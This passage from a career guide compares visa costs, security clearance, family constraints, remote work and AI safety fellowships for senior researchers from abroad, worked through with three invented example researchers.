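| Five-year Global Talent visa | Application | Surcharge | Total |
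|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | £766 | £5,175 | £5,941 |
| Partner | £766 | £5,175 | £5,941 |
| Child aged 14 | £766 | £3,880 | £4,646 |
| Child aged 8 | £766 | £3,880 | £4,646 |
| Whole family | £3,064 | £18,110 | £21,174 |

At $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $27,500, or 46% of the family's $60,000 savings. If moving to London cost another $27,500, the same as the Bay Area move without the car, the family would arrive with only $5,000 left.

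These figures use the fees in the government's guide as of June 2026. The April increase of 6–7% in many visa fees didn't apply to Global Talent, and Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, confirmed that the surcharge also stayed the same. But UK Visas and Immigration's *UK visa fees* (2014), which the agency keeps updating, lists newer fees for 8 October 2026, which families should check before they budget.

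The family can reduce the first payment to £13,930 by choosing three-year visas, and the mathematician might be able to settle at the end. Settling then would save £7,244 in surcharges, but if settlement took longer, the family would have to renew and pay again. Settlement costs £3,226 each, or £12,904 for four people. On five-year Skilled Worker visas, the family would pay £24,582 in advance, which is £3,408 more than on Global Talent.

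It makes sense for the mathematician to get the endorsement before the family applies for visas, because a refusal would then cost them only the £561 endorsement fee. The University of Edinburgh warns that the Home Office doesn't refund this fee if the endorsement is refused.

The surcharge is also a serious obstacle for the Nigerian statistician, who has $5,000 in savings. A three-year visa would cost £3,871 (about $5,030), slightly more than those savings. A two-year visa would cost £2,836 (about $3,700), leaving only about $1,300 for a flight and a deposit.

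### Who can reimburse the charges

Employers may reimburse the fees and surcharge but don't have to. The University of Oxford has a policy on which costs a department can cover, according to its *Global Talent visa costs*. Oxford also offers a visa loan through its payroll, but not to people employed only by one of its colleges. Edinburgh has a reimbursement policy too.

In 2026, the UK government introduced a scheme to refund visa fees for fast-growing firms that hire from abroad (Koopman, 2026, *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups*). It opened on 16 June for certain industries only (Jordan, 2026, *Visa Fees Reimbursement Scheme for Scale Ups*). A safety start-up might qualify, but a university or charity probably wouldn't.

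Before accepting an offer, candidates should ask the same questions they would ask about relocation money, and whether the employer covers their partner and children as well. In its October 2026 budget, the government stopped treating an employer's sponsorship fee and levy as a taxable benefit, but this change doesn't apply to the family's own charges. For the mathematician, a full refund would be worth more than a £20,000 signing bonus, because income tax would take a large part of the bonus.

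### The argument over the charges

Critics say these costs keep researchers away. According to Blackhurst's *AI is about to change our lives*, the House of Lords science and technology committee wrote to ministers in February 2025 that barriers to students and early-career scientists were "an act of national self-harm". Blackhurst also cites a Royal Society estimate that a family of four paid £20,974 for a five-year Global Talent visa, 57% more than in 2021. The total is now £200 higher because each application fee has since risen by £50.

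In *How the UK can seize on Trump's immigration mistakes*, an opinion essay in Transformer, Willemyns wanted the government to waive the surcharge for Global Talent visa holders or exempt those with private health cover. But Willemyns, who co-founded the think tank Centre for British Progress, also argued that the main bottleneck is that too few people know about Britain's visas. If that is right, a waiver alone wouldn't bring in many more researchers.

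The Home Office argues that migrants benefit most from the immigration system and should help pay for it. It wants its work on migration and borders to be largely self-funding. According to the Commons Library briefing, the department's visa agency aims to collect more than twice what it spends, and the surplus helps pay for border security. The Treasury has been more sympathetic to researchers. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, promised in January 2025 to look again at visas for AI and the life sciences. The October 2026 budget widened several visa routes but didn't announce a surcharge waiver.

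Critics have a better argument in the Migration Advisory Committee's figures than in the price. The committee estimated that people who came on Global Talent visas in 2022/23 would each contribute about £420,000 more to public finances over their lifetimes than they cost. Waiving the surcharge for a family like the mathematician's would lose the government £18,110 if the family would have come anyway. The waiver would pay for itself if it attracted about one extra researcher for every 22 who were already coming.

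This calculation assumes that the extra researchers would earn as much as the others. The committee expected the lowest-earning fifth on the route to cost the state money over their lifetimes. The critics also rely mainly on prices and have not counted the researchers who stayed away. A senior scientist earning £245,000 at a lab would recover the family's costs within a few months, so the charges probably deter postdocs and people from poorer countries much more.

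### Who can work at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is open to more foreigners than most government employers. It can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, reports in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that AISI asked for help in 2024 with recruiting the best people in the world, and that other employers compete hard for these specialists.

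Non-technical jobs follow the ordinary civil service rules. Candidates qualify if they are Commonwealth citizens, have settled in Britain or meet certain other conditions. India and Nigeria belong to the Commonwealth, so the mathematician and the statistician could apply for a policy post, although they would still need a visa. The post would probably be closed to the American physicist because the United States is not a member.

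Security clearance is a bigger hurdle than nationality for someone arriving from abroad. The requirements vary by job, and some jobs need only basic checks.

| Check | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|
| Baseline check of identity and criminal record | No general minimum |
| Counter Terrorism Check | At least 2 years |
| Security Check | At least 2 years |
| Developed Vetting | At least 10 years |

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* advert, for researchers who want to work on controlling AI agents, requires the baseline check and states a "strong preference" for people eligible for the Counter Terrorism Check. A professor who arrives from India would usually need to live in Britain for two years to meet that preference. They may still get the job, but a similar candidate who already lives in London has an advantage.

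The professor could get around this by spending the first two years at a British university on a Global Talent visa and then applying to AISI. By then, the professor would meet the usual residence requirement and have referees in the field. AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles in November 2026, so for many candidates a university post may be the only one of the two available.

AISI lets staff work in London or in government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Edinburgh and several other cities. The mathematician's family couldn't live in London on the institute's lowest salary, but might manage in Cardiff.

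### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Other countries offer fast permits too, but most have few safety jobs.

| | How quickly can a senior researcher get a permit? | Are there safety posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Often within one or two months | Some, mainly in Montreal and Toronto |
| European Union | Usually one to three months, depending on the country | Scattered, and the AI Office normally requires EU citizenship |
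| Singapore | Often within a few weeks | Few, mainly at universities and a government-backed institute |

Canada probably offers the best combination of speed and jobs. Its Global Talent Stream aims to process work permits in two weeks for certain occupations, including mathematicians and statisticians, once the government has approved the employer's request. Applicants from countries with busy visa offices may wait longer. The American physicist could instead apply at the border under a trade agreement, with a job offer. Possible employers include universities and LawZero, a safety nonprofit in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio. Canada's AI safety institute also funds outside research.

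In most EU countries, a foreign scientist can get a researcher's permit after signing a hosting agreement with a university or institute. Companies more often use the EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers that requires a minimum salary, which differs between countries. In Germany, the standard minimum was about €50,700 in 2026. A professor with a job offer can realistically get either permit, but finding the offer may take far longer than getting the permit.

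The most prominent safety employer in the EU is the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI law. Its staff must normally be citizens of an EU country, so a work permit doesn't help, and none of the three invented researchers could apply. The rule also helps explain why the employers in Barnes's survey found it so hard to recruit Europeans who know AI.

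Singapore usually decides on an Employment Pass, its main permit for professionals, within a few weeks. The minimum salary rises with age, and in 2025 it was S$10,700 a month (about US$99,000 a year) for most applicants aged 45 or over. The 46-year-old mathematician would need a much better-paid post than a junior researcher would. Most applicants in 2025 also had to pass a points test. People with outstanding research achievements can apply for a five-year pass that isn't tied to one employer, but they would still have to find safety work, which few organisations in Singapore offer.

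## Partners, children and parents

A researcher with a good offer and a permit may still turn the job down because of family. New graduates often have nobody to consult, but by 46, the age of the invented mathematician, a person may have a partner with a career, a child halfway through school and parents in their seventies.

### How strongly family ties hold researchers in place

The best evidence that family limits senior researchers' moves concerns parents of teenagers. Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin (2017), in *The mobility of elite life scientists*, studied the careers of 10,051 leading life scientists in the United States. These scientists seemed unwilling to move while their children were aged 14 to 17, mothers more so than fathers.

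Ganguli's *Why do scientists move and why should we care?* describes a study of scientists' moves that used hand-collected birth years for their children and looked mainly at moves between institutions at least 50 miles apart. These long moves peaked just before the oldest child started high school and again after the youngest finished. Shorter moves showed no similar peaks, so the scientists were probably avoiding a change of school and friends for their children rather than a change of employer.

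On this pattern, the mathematician's family has just missed one good time to move, and the next comes in about four years, when the older child has left school and the younger is 12. If they miss that too, they may wait until the mathematician is 56.

By contrast, a 2021 Swiss survey found that, among academics with partners, professors felt less constrained than doctoral students in where they could work, by about 0.29 standard deviations. Having a partner who was also an academic raised the constraint by 0.17 standard deviations, and having children raised it by 0.09. *Does love in the ivory tower fix the leaky pipeline?* (Velicu, Fauvelais and colleagues, 2026) reports these results, based on answers from 6,067 academics, about 15% of those invited.

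However, the survey asked whether people were less mobile than would be good for their careers, and a professor with a permanent post may have little reason to move. They might answer differently after a job offer in London. People who couldn't move when they were younger may also have left academia before becoming professors.

Young researchers feel these ties too. In *Results of the 2022 ECFA Early-Career Researchers Panel survey on career prospects* (2024), a survey of particle physicists, one respondent wrote, "I declined jobs not to leave my partner". The main effect of age is that researchers have more people to consider, and the case that age makes moving harder is strongest for parents of teenagers.

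### Whose career suffers

Women and men in the Swiss survey felt equally constrained by their partners, but women move abroad slightly less. *A gender perspective on the global migration of scholars* (Zhao, Akbaritabar and colleagues, 2023) used 33 million publications to trace researchers between countries. In 2013–2017, 4.6% of women and 5.6% of men moved. The gap was wider in 1998–2002, when 4.3% of women and 6% of men moved.

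The larger difference appears after a couple moves. *Moving to Opportunity, Together* (Jayachandran, Nassal and colleagues, 2026) used government records on 19,953 German and 47,313 Swedish couples who moved to a new local labour market. It compared each person's earnings before and after the move, allowing for age, education and the birth of children. Over roughly the first five years, men earned about 10% more in Germany and 6% more in Sweden. Women's earnings hardly changed in that period but rose in the longer run.

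Couples choose when to move but not when they are laid off, so the team also looked at mass layoffs. After a man was laid off, couples in Germany became about 50% more likely to relocate, and couples in Sweden twice as likely. A woman's layoff made no difference. The couples seem to have given a woman's income less weight than a man's, even when she had the higher earning potential.

*Following Along* (Feuillade, 2024) found a worse result in French records. Women with partners lost about 7% of their earnings in the two years after a move, and total household income usually fell. All these people moved within their own countries, where both partners could work immediately, so a partner who needs a work permit would probably do worse.

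*Leaving Academia* (Fisher, Tao and colleagues, 2025) has the closest evidence on academic couples. They surveyed staff at 100 American colleges and universities, with a response rate of 22.5%, and analysed 4,425 people whose partners were academics or had meant to be. About 22% of the partners had left that path. A third of those who left did so for personal reasons, such as putting the respondent's career first.

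Women and men left at similar rates overall, though women in medicine were more likely than men to leave for personal reasons. Among partners with jobs, those who left for personal reasons earned very roughly $20,000 a year less than those who left for professional reasons, and the gap was largest for women. The survey can't include couples in which both partners had left academia, so it may understate the harm.

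Recruiting a senior woman may be harder than recruiting a man with the same record, because her family is less likely to move for her job.

### The case of Geoffrey Irving

Family can also lead a senior researcher to leave a job they like. In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to return to the Bay Area "for family reasons". He had joined the institute from Google DeepMind and called the AISI job his favourite to date. He gave no details, so we don't know whether the reasons mainly concerned a partner, children or parents.

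Irving planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research and keep advising AISI. He could do this because the Bay Area has many people and funders in the field. A researcher whose family needed them in Lagos or Ohio would have had fewer options. AISI still had to fill his very senior post, and he used the announcement to ask experienced research directors to consider taking it.

### Whether a partner can work

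The partner's right to work depends mostly on which permit the researcher holds.

| Researcher's permit | Partner's permit | Can the partner work? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | H-4 | Only at a late stage of the green-card process | Often one to two years |
| O-1A | O-3 | No | – |
| J-1 | J-2 | Yes, with a work card | Usually some months after arrival |
| L-1 | L-2 | Yes | On arrival |
| UK Global Talent or Skilled Worker | Dependant | Yes, in almost any job | On arrival |

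The exception for H-4 partners dates from the Department of Homeland Security's *Employment Authorization for Certain H–4 Dependent Spouses* (2015). According to North Dakota State University's *H-4 Employment Quick Reference*, the H-1B worker must have an approved green-card petition or an extension beyond the sixth year. The partner then applies for a work card, which can take several more months. Children on an H-4 can't work.

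An employer that files an outstanding-researcher petition soon after hiring could cut the whole wait to under a year. If it must first show that no suitable American is available, two years is more realistic. The O-1A may get the mathematician to a lab sooner, but the partner can't work while the family relies on it.

A partner who has a work card can still lose the right to work if the card expires before a new one is approved. On 30 October 2025, the government stopped automatically extending most cards during renewal, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS moves to end automatic extension of employment authorization documents*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that an employer can't keep someone on during a gap between cards. During the pandemic, partners could apply for renewal only 180 days ahead, but decisions took longer than that and many had to leave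 their jobs, according to SHRM's *USCIS Makes Work Authorization Easier for Certain Spouses*.

The government also wants to abolish the H-4 exception. According to RN Law Group's *Will Trump Eliminate the H-4 EAD?*, this is a long-term item on the government's 2026 agenda, with no proposed rule and no date. The Biden administration withdrew an earlier proposal, which spared about 100,000 partners, mostly women from India, according to the law firm Fredrikson. Indian couples remain the most exposed because Indians hold most H-1Bs and wait longest for green cards.

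Britain's rules for partners are much simpler than America's. A partner can take any job except sportsperson or coach, according to Gherson's *How family members can join you on the Global Talent visa*. Britain also accepts unmarried partners, according to the government's guide *Apply for the Global Talent visa*. American dependant visas require marriage, so an unmarried couple may want to decide whether to marry before the employer files any paperwork.

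### Licences that don't transfer

A partner's right to work doesn't help much if their profession requires a local licence. An Indian doctor who moves to the United States must usually pass the national licensing exams and repeat several years of hospital training, although some states have relaxed this. In Britain, the same doctor normally needs to pass two exams and register with the General Medical Council.

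Lawyers face a similar problem. England lets qualified foreign lawyers take its solicitors' exam and may excuse them from parts of it. New York allows some foreign-trained lawyers to sit its bar exam, while many other states require an American law degree first.

A partner in a licensed profession may need a new license even when moving within the United States, because each state licenses its own professionals. A lawyer who follows a professor from Ohio to Berkeley will generally have to pass a California exam. The partner should contact the licensing body before the researcher accepts the job, since preparation may take a year and can often begin before the move.

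### Children

Britain's age limit for dependent children is 18, compared with 21 in the United States. Children over 18 can apply only if they already live in Britain as dependants, according to the University of Oxford's *Dependant of Global Talent visa holder*. If the mathematician's family waits four years for the older child to finish school, that child could still live with them in California as a dependant until turning 21, but couldn't go with them to London.

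Moving now could instead disrupt the older child's schooling. In England, pupils spend the years from 14 to 16 preparing for national exams, and a child who arrives halfway through may have to repeat a year. English universities usually charge the lower home fee only to students who have settled status and have lived in Britain for three years. The older child could qualify at about 18 if the family settles after three years, but if settlement takes five, the parents may have to pay overseas fees, which are often two or three times as high.

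Custody can prevent a move altogether, so a researcher who shares custody should see a family lawyer before an immigration lawyer. A separated parent usually needs the other parent's consent or a court's permission to take a child to live abroad, and leaving without it may be a crime. Many American custody orders also restrict moves within the country. British visa rules normally require both parents to live in Britain or be moving there, unless one has sole responsibility for the child.

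### Parents

Researchers can hardly ever bring their parents. British work visas allow only partners and children as dependants, according to the University of Cambridge's *Family members of individuals with a Global Talent/Skilled Worker/GAE visa*. After settling in Britain, a researcher can apply for a parent who needs long-term daily care that the parent can't get or afford in their own country, but few families meet that test.

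In the United States, only citizens can sponsor a parent for a green card, and the mathematician could usually become a citizen only five years after getting a green card. Canada's "super visa" lets the parents of citizens and permanent residents stay for up to five years at a time, although the family must buy private health insurance.

Most researchers will therefore have to arrange care from a distance. An only child who now drives a parent to hospital every week would have to pay someone else or ask relatives to do it.

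### When losing a job means leaving the country

If a researcher on a temporary American work permit is made redundant, the whole family may have to leave the country. Delmer (2025) explains in *H-4 Spouse Eligibility for Employment Authorization* that the family's H-4 status ends when the worker's H-1B status does. A partner working on an H-4 then loses the right to work, so the family can lose both incomes at once.

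The usual 60 days is very little time to find a senior research job, since professors are used to searches that last most of a year. The family would also have to end its lease, sell the car and take the children out of school, perhaps a month before exams.

On a Global Talent visa, the mathematician could stay in the UK after losing a post in London, and the partner could keep working. In the United States, the best protection is for the partner to get their own work permit. If either partner's job ended, that person and the children could then apply to become the other partner's dependants. A contract with three or four months' notice also helps, and it costs the employer little if the researcher keeps working.

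### The mathematician's household over two years

Suppose the mathematician's partner could earn $80,000 a year in the Bay Area but couldn't work there for the first two years. The table uses the nonprofit salaries and living costs from the earlier comparison of cities, and assumes the partner would earn 20% less in London, or £49,000. A partner at home would save the family $15,000 a year in childcare.

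| | India | Bay Area, partner can't work | Bay Area, partner works | London, partner works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined salary per year | $60,000 | $180,000 | $260,000 | $207,000 |
| Left after main bills, per year | $35,000 | $58,000 | $90,000 | $78,000 |
| Left after two years | $70,000 | $116,000 | $180,000 | $156,000 |
| Cost of moving and UK visas | – | −$42,500 | −$42,500 | −$55,000 |
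| Final amount | $70,000 | $73,500 | $137,500 | $101,000 |

After two years in the Bay Area on one income, the family has only $3,500 more than if they had stayed in India, and they have had to pay Californian prices for food and everything else. They would be better off in London, despite the lower salary and the visa charges, because the partner could work from the first week.

The result depends heavily on the partner finding a job that quickly. If the partner earned nothing in London for two years, the family would finish with about $20,000. If the researcher worked at a Bay Area lab, the family would finish with more than $350,000 even on one income, so the ban on the partner working would hurt the partner's career much more than the family's budget.

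The partner's income also affects which offers the family can afford to accept. AISI's lowest salary doesn't cover the family's main bills on its own, but if the partner earned £49,000, the family would have about £36,000 left after paying them.

### Why the statistician must be able to travel

The Nigerian statistician has no partner or children to move, but needs to be able to reach two elderly parents if one falls ill. Suppose the statistician sends the parents $3,000 a year, with a 5% transfer fee, and flies home twice a year, at $1,000 a trip from London or $1,800 from San Francisco.

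| | London, AISI's lowest salary | Bay Area nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Left after main bills | $27,000 | $80,000 |
| Parents, transfer fees and flights | $5,150 | $6,750 |
| Share of what is left | 19% | 8% |

The American job looks far better on these figures. But every trip home would probably require another visa application, and a refusal could end the income that supports the parents. The statistician could avoid that risk by staying in California, and could then keep supporting the parents but not visit them.

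A British work visa normally allows repeated travel, and the statistician's parents could apply to visit for up to six months. Long absences can delay settlement, because the rules have generally allowed no more than 180 days abroad in any 12 months, and a parent's long illness could use up those days. The statistician should ask for a written right to take several weeks of unpaid leave or to work from Nigeria for that long, and should set aside enough money for an urgent flight.

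### A job for the partner, a later start or a year apart

Universities sometimes create a post for a partner. With a salary of $80,000 plus benefits, the post might cost about $100,000 a year. A university or research nonprofit could also sponsor the partner for an H-1B outside the lottery, so the partner wouldn't have to wait for the H-4 exception. *The relationship between parenting engagement and academic performance* supports hiring couples because women with academic partners performed better in its data.

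But a safety nonprofit with 20 staff seldom has a suitable second job, and if it employs both partners and its funding runs out, both lose their income. Fisher and colleagues also note that universities may push partners into posts that fit them badly, or stigmatise them as "trailing" spouses. A raise of about $49,000 would help the mathematician's Bay Area budget as much as the partner's $80,000 job and cost the employer half as much, but it would not help the partner's career.

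Starting later leaves the employer with a vacancy and costs the mathematician's family about $23,000 for each year they stay in India, but it gives a child time to finish an exam course and a partner time to prepare for a licence. The employer can also file the green-card petition before the mathematician arrives. If USCIS approves it in time, the partner could apply for a work permit soon after arriving on an H-4 visa, instead of waiting two years. A delay won't work if the grant would expire first, the employer needs a supervisor now, or the older child would turn 18 before a move to Britain.

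In a split year, the researcher goes first and the family stays behind. The mathematician's family would have about $77,500 left for the year, compared with $58,000 if all four moved. The $77,500 includes the partner's salary and allows for a one-bedroom flat in the Bay Area, three trips home and $18,000 of bills in India. The family could also find out whether the job suits the mathematician before the partner gives up their own job.

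Separation is also hard on the parent who stays with the children. The neuroscientist Ali Twelvetrees moved from Philadelphia to London with a young child in 2016 while her husband finished a research project. In *Part of the research family*, she called the year very hard emotionally and financially, and described the daily routine without shared childcare as "relentless". A doctoral student interviewed for *An intersectional gender analysis of familial and socio-cultural drivers*, a study of African scientists, had put her own travel on hold while her scientist husband was away, and she was thinking of leaving research.

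If the partner is moving later, the couple should agree on when the time apart will end and check how the delay affects the family's permits. The University of Edinburgh's *Bringing your family* confirms that dependants can follow a Global Talent holder later, though this postpones the partner's settlement.

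## Remote work, short stays and posts at home

A researcher who can't relocate, or whose family can't, can still enter AI safety through a remote job with an organisation abroad, a stay of a few months, a grant for safety research at their own university, or a post with a local group. These options avoid most of the cost of moving a household, but they make it harder to meet the people who share ideas and recommend one another for jobs.

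### Remote jobs with an employer abroad

Jobs advertised as remote are usually open only to people in certain countries. Anthropic's Fellows Program, a placement for newcomers to safety research, accepts remote participants only if they live in the United States, Britain or Canada and already have permission to work there. Anthropic's advert for a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a role for philosophers, economists, lawyers and similar scholars, allows some remote work, but only within the United States. The two nonprofits that publish city-by-city salaries on Escape the City do hire in other countries, and FAR AI has offered remote engineering jobs. Candidates should ask which countries an employer accepts before applying.

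Employers limit the countries they hire in because an employer with staff abroad has to follow that country's tax and employment law. A lab with a London office can easily add another person in Britain to its payroll. A nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to hire one mathematician in India has two practical choices.

The nonprofit can hire the mathematician as a contractor, who sends an invoice every month and pays their own tax, pension and insurance. This takes a few days to set up. But contractors usually get no paid leave and little notice when a contract ends, and if the nonprofit sets their hours and is their only client, the authorities may decide that they are really employees and demand unpaid contributions.

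The nonprofit can instead use an *employer of record*, a company that legally employs someone in their own country on behalf of an organisation abroad. The mathematician gets an Indian employment contract and payslips, while the nonprofit decides what they work on. Anthropic engages its Conceptual Reasoning Fellows this way even in the United States.

Suppose the salary is $80,000, the employer's contributions are 10% and the employer of record charges $600 a month. The nonprofit then pays $95,200 a year:

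$80,000 + $8,000 + (12 × $600) = $95,200

A contractor who accepts $80,000 therefore saves the nonprofit about $15,000 and should ask for closer to $95,000.

Remote employees normally owe income tax where they live and work, not where the employer is. The mathematician would pay Indian tax and generally no American income tax on work done in India. Working from another country for several months can create a second tax bill, so it is worth getting tax advice before a long visit to the head office. People working in their own country need no work permit, but those who keep a university post will need the university's consent, and many universities limit outside work to about a day a week.

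In the two Escape the City adverts, remote staff in other countries earn about 30% less than those in San Francisco. Even after that cut, the mathematician's income would rise. On a salary of $80,000, the family would have $61,000 a year left after its main bills, compared with $35,000 now. This assumes that the partner kept their Indian job and the family paid 35% tax on the extra $40,000.

| The mathematician's family | Left after two years, minus moving and visa costs |
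|---|---|
| Stays in the present job | $70,000 |
| Bay Area nonprofit, partner can't work | $73,500 |
| London, both work | $101,000 |
| Remote job from India, both work | $122,000 |
| Bay Area nonprofit, both work | $137,500 |

The remote job ranks second, and probably first after adjusting for prices in India. But the mathematician would have to give up a permanent professorship to take it, unless the university grants unpaid leave.

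Time zones are a bigger problem for some people than others. The table shows how many working hours two people share if both work from nine to five local time. The ranges reflect summer and winter time.

| Home | Shared hours with San Francisco | Shared hours with London |
|---|---|---|
| American Midwest | 6 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Nigeria | 0 | 7–8 |

A 9 a.m. meeting in San Francisco starts at 10:30 p.m. in India during the winter. With two children, the mathematician could manage that once a week but not every day. London would be much easier, and the Nigerian statistician's working hours would be almost the same as London's.

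Access to a lab's internal models may matter less than candidates fear. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, even when they work in the shared offices in Berkeley or London, so someone in Lagos with the same budget could in principle run many of the same experiments. That computing budget is large, at about $15,000 a month. But a lab may refuse to let people abroad do work that needs its unreleased models or internal tools.

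When a remote job goes wrong, it usually happens gradually. The researcher hears about decisions after the meeting and gets smaller, better-defined tasks, and the manager keeps rescheduling their weekly call. After six months, a remote researcher should be able to name one project they helped choose and two colleagues who would recommend them. If they can't, the job isn't providing what an established newcomer needs most.

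### Whether distance makes research worse

In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Nature, 2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu examined 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications. Across fields, periods and team sizes, teams spread over several places were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place.

Their measure of disruption depends on later citations. Suppose that *a* later papers cite a paper but none of its references, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only the references. The score is

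*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If *a* is 50, *b* is 20 and *c* is 30, the score is 0.3. A high score means that people who use the paper no longer feel a need to cite the work it built on.

The study's explanation is that distant co-authors tended to work together on technical tasks late in a project, and less often on coming up with the idea or designing the research. This is discouraging for senior newcomers, because employers mainly want them for their ability to choose good problems.

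The result may not reflect the effect of working from home. Nobody assigned the teams at random, and scientists may form distant teams for different kinds of projects, such as pooling data from many laboratories. Addresses on a paper don't show how often the authors met, and most of the papers appeared before video calls became routine. Disruption is also only one kind of value. A careful test of whether a known safety method still works on a new model could be very useful but score close to zero for disruption.

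In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav avoided the problem of self-selected teams by randomly assigning pairs of people to think of new uses for a product, either in the same room or by video. The video pairs had fewer ideas but were no worse at choosing the best one. In a similar test, about 1,500 engineers in five countries also had fewer ideas over video. Both tests used short tasks, though, so the results may not apply to research projects, which last for months.

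Together the two studies are decent evidence for meeting in person while choosing a problem and doing much of the remaining work apart. They are less useful for deciding whether someone in India or Nigeria should take a remote job, because both compare distant teams with teams in one place, while a statistician who can't get a visa has to choose between a distant team and no team.

### Short stays and who they suit

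Paid fellowships in AI safety typically last six weeks to six months. Most are meant for people early in their careers, but one that opened in autumn 2026 is for professors.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Place | Permission to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–500,000 a year, in proportion | San Francisco preferred, remote possible | Not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | Berkeley, London, or remote in three countries | Must already have it |
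| Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | 4 months | $100,000–167,000 in total | San Francisco, some remote in the US | Must already have it |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,600 a week, plus housing | Berkeley, London, some remote | J-1 for Berkeley, no help for London |
| Astra | About 6 months | $8,400 a month | Berkeley, rarely remote | J-1 |
| Principles of Intelligence | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, plus housing | Cape Town | Letters for a short-stay visa |

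Anthropic's Residency is aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, founders and senior engineers, and requires no background in machine learning. Residents get time to study, a mentor, a computing budget and access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A three-month stay pays $87,500 to $125,000. Established people therefore don't face the large pay cut that fellowships are criticized for, but they aren't guaranteed a job at the end.

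Anthropic's research residency pays almost as well in Britain as in the United States. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job-board copy of the advert, lists pay of £265,000 to £375,000 a year, or about $345,000 to $488,000. The Fellows Program, by contrast, pays 22% less in London than in the United States. Applicants for the residency take a technical assessment, so a theorist who hasn't written code for ten years would benefit from practising first.

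The Residency has drawbacks for a professor. Residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, which may be an adjustment for someone who has run a group for 15 years. Most of the company's full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco, so a resident who goes on to take one could face the questions of permits and family again. Foreign applicants should also ask who would arrange permission to work, since Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for either of its fellowships. Applications for the first round closed on 22 November 2026.

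The Fellows Program suits professors less well because applicants must be fluent in Python and the projects are mostly experiments. Still, of the more than 200 people who have taken part since early 2025, over 35% later joined Anthropic full-time and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic chose them from a large pool, and some would have found safety jobs anyway, so the 35% figure doesn't measure the programme's effect.

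The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship is one of the few well-paid openings for a philosopher or a legal scholar. Part of the work is to make Anthropic's model, Claude, better at reasoning in the fellow's subject, which does not necessarily make it safer. Someone who wants to work on safety would do well to agree on the project before accepting. The fellowship runs from 12 January to 8 May 2027, so an American professor would need leave for the whole spring term.

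#### MATS, Astra and Cape Town

MATS is open to people at every level of experience, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Besides experimental work, it has separate tracks for theory, policy, security and other subjects, and the mathematician could apply for the theory track. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week, but exceptionally strong candidates with other serious commitments can sometimes work 20. Anyone who needs a J-1 can't work part-time in Berkeley and would have to do so from Britain or remotely.

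MATS can often offer a London desk to someone who fails to get an American visa, but it provides no visa support there. An academic on sabbatical can sometimes do research in Britain as a visitor for up to 12 months. However, academics making this 12-month visit are expected to be experts in the field they already work in, which is awkward for someone changing fields. Applicants would be safer getting advice before booking a flight.

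According to MATS's announcement for its summer 2026 programme, about half of fellows are international, and around 75% continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows can do the extension remotely if their mentor supports it. The extension may be the most useful part for someone with a family, who could spend 12 weeks in Berkeley and then work with the same mentor from home for up to a year.

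Astra is harder to combine with a university post. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* requires full-time work in Berkeley from September 2026 to February 2027, strong Python skills and a coding test. It also encourages applicants to name a referee from Constellation's own network, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Constellation welcomes people from neighbouring fields, and over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. But one recent fellow, quoted in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, praised it as everything "a junior AI safety researcher could ask for", so it may suit junior researchers better than professors.

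Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, looks for researchers in fields related to complex or intelligent behaviour, from ecology and neuroscience to philosophy. Its first winter fellowship brings about 20 people to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It accepts applications from any country and pays for housing, meals on working days and a return flight. The fellowship is mainly for PhD students and postdocs, but others with comparable research experience can apply.

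#### What the invented researchers would gain or lose

The next table compares the programme's pay with the salary each person would lose by taking unpaid leave for the length of the programme. Both amounts are before tax. The table uses the lowest rate for a three-month Residency and excludes the value of free housing.

| Programme | Physicist | Mathematician | Statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Residency | +$53,000 | +$78,000 | +$86,000 |
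| Anthropic Fellows | +$20,000 | +$54,000 | +$64,000 |
| MATS | −$13,000 | +$10,000 | +$17,000 |
| Astra | −$20,000 | +$30,000 | +$46,000 |
| Principles of Intelligence | −$26,000 | −$1,000 | +$7,000 |

The statistician has the most to gain from every programme but can't join several of them. The Fellows Program requires an existing right to work in one of three rich countries, and the American entry ban rules out a J-1 visa for MATS or Astra. The remaining options are Cape Town, a remote place at MATS and perhaps a remote Residency.

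The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy offers policy researchers a similar option. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* pays senior fellows $24,000 for three months of work in Washington, in London or at home. But all fellows must spend the first two weeks in Washington, so even remote fellows must be able to enter the United States.

#### Visiting posts and sabbaticals

A professor who is already working on AI safety can use a sabbatical to learn about the field. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* offers three to six months in Berkeley with housing, travel and weekday meals but no stipend. Visitors continue their own research and come in about three days a week. This is a very good deal for someone whose university keeps paying them, but a bad one for someone on unpaid leave. Constellation can sometimes arrange a paid residency for people who couldn't otherwise afford to come. Its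 *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* also describes a year-long salaried position for experienced people who want to follow their own research plans.

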